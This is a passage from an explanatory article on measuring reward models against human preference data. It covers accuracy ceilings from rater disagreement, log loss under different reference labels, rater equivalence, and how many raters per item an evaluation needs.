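The model is the same in every row. A reward model with 80% accuracy on one benchmark may therefore be no better than one with 74% on another if the first benchmark used larger panels. Removing contested pairs has a similar effect. If the developer keeps only the pairs with a 90% majority, the perfect model scores 90% on single votes.

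Developers can estimate the ceiling from how often two raters agree. If they agree with probability a and there are no ties, the ceiling for single votes is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so their ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is at the upper limit if every pair of responses splits raters about 84 to 16, and at the lower limit if raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. At the lower limit, a reward model with 72% accuracy would have almost nothing left to learn about which response is more popular.

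A model given information about who is voting can exceed the ceiling if the population is divided, because it can predict each subgroup's choice, but not if the disagreement comes from random mistakes.

The choice of reference label can also change which of two reward models scores higher. If each label is a single vote, ranking a 90–10 pair correctly instead of incorrectly raises the expected number of matches by 0.8, compared with 0.1 for a 55–45 pair, so one clear pair counts as much as eight close ones. If each label is the majority vote of a very large panel, every pair counts the same, and a model that is good at close calls can overtake one that avoids obvious mistakes.

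If each pair has a correct answer, errors in the labels still distort the score, even though disagreement doesn't impose a ceiling. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the labels are correct, so a perfect classifier scores 90%. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time can get the same score if it makes all the mistakes the raters made. A language model trained on human votes could plausibly share raters' mistakes, for example by favoring the same confident falsehoods.

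### Measures that register preference strength

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so Raj's PEBS could improve predicted ratings without changing pairwise accuracy. Log loss (cross-entropy) also depends on the size of the reward gap, but it is lowest at the correct gap only if the test uses individual votes.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and four reward models give A different chances of winning. The table shows each model's expected loss with three kinds of reference label, where lower is better.

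| Predicted chance that A wins | Single votes | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | **0.673** | 0.654 | 0.511 |
| 65% | 0.678 | **0.649** | 0.434 |
| 88% | 0.927 | 0.831 | **0.127** |

The model that correctly predicts 60% has the lowest loss only when the test uses single votes. When the test uses majority labels from three raters, the model that predicts 65% has the lowest loss, and it has the inflated reward gap that training on such labels produces. With a very large panel, the most overconfident of the four models has the lowest loss. A developer who trains and tests on majority labels will therefore not notice that the reward gaps are too large.

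Even a perfect model has a log loss above 0 when people disagree. In this example, its loss is only 0.02 lower than a coin flip's, so small differences in log loss can matter. Resnick and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to interpret, rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of people whose combined votes predict another person's vote at least as well as the model does. If a reward model has a rater equivalence of 2, a developer would need to ask two people about each pair to predict a third person's choice equally well.

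Rater equivalence also depends on how the researchers combine the human panel's votes, because a poor method makes the panel look worse and the model look better. Resnick and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of the next vote from the votes so far, and prove that this is the best method for log loss. But rater equivalence, like log loss on anonymous votes, can't distinguish a divided population from one with a weak preference.

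### How many raters does a test need?

The number of raters needed depends on what the test measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of two models with different numbers of items and raters per item, using datasets about toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related posts. For every dataset, at least one measure could reliably distinguish the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, but this almost always required more than ten raters per item.

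In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. If the test only measures whether a model matches the majority label, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. If it measures how well the model predicts the split among raters, adding raters helps more, because three votes give a poor estimate of the vote share on an item.

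These simulations treated every rating as coming from a different person. In practice, each rater judges many items, so one person's habits affect many ratings. Suppose the rate at which people prefer system X varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. If ten people cast 100 votes each, differences between them alone give X's win rate a standard error of about 3 points, however many prompts they judge. If 1,000 people cast one vote each, the total standard error is about 1.6 points.

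Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, took this into account. They simulated one model whose answers followed the human ratings and another with 30% of its answers randomly changed. They then found the fewest ratings needed to reliably show that the first was better. The table gives the results for two measures, with the best number of raters per item in parentheses.

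| Dataset | Accounts for each rater's habits? | Accuracy on the most common label | Error in predicted vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | No | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| Chatbot safety | Yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxic comments | No | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxic comments | Yes | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

Accounting for raters' habits weakened the evidence in every case. On toxic comments, testing with accuracy took five times as many ratings. On chatbot safety, it took the same number, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Testing with accuracy usually requires more items rather than more raters per item, but the chatbot safety test worked best with 40 raters per item.

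Changing 30% of the answers creates a large difference between two models. When Pandita and colleagues changed only 20% and accounted for raters' habits, accuracy on the chatbot safety data could not reliably separate the models, even with 50,000 ratings. Real systems at the top of a leaderboard may differ by less. None of these datasets contains comparisons of two responses, so the exact numbers may not apply to preference data.

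A test that scores a model's predictions against single votes needs fewer raters per pair, because it doesn't have to estimate the vote share on each pair. One vote on each of 1,000 pairs gives an average log loss at least as precise as ten votes on each of 100 pairs, provided enough different people take part. To estimate the ceiling, the developer also needs a second vote on some pairs.
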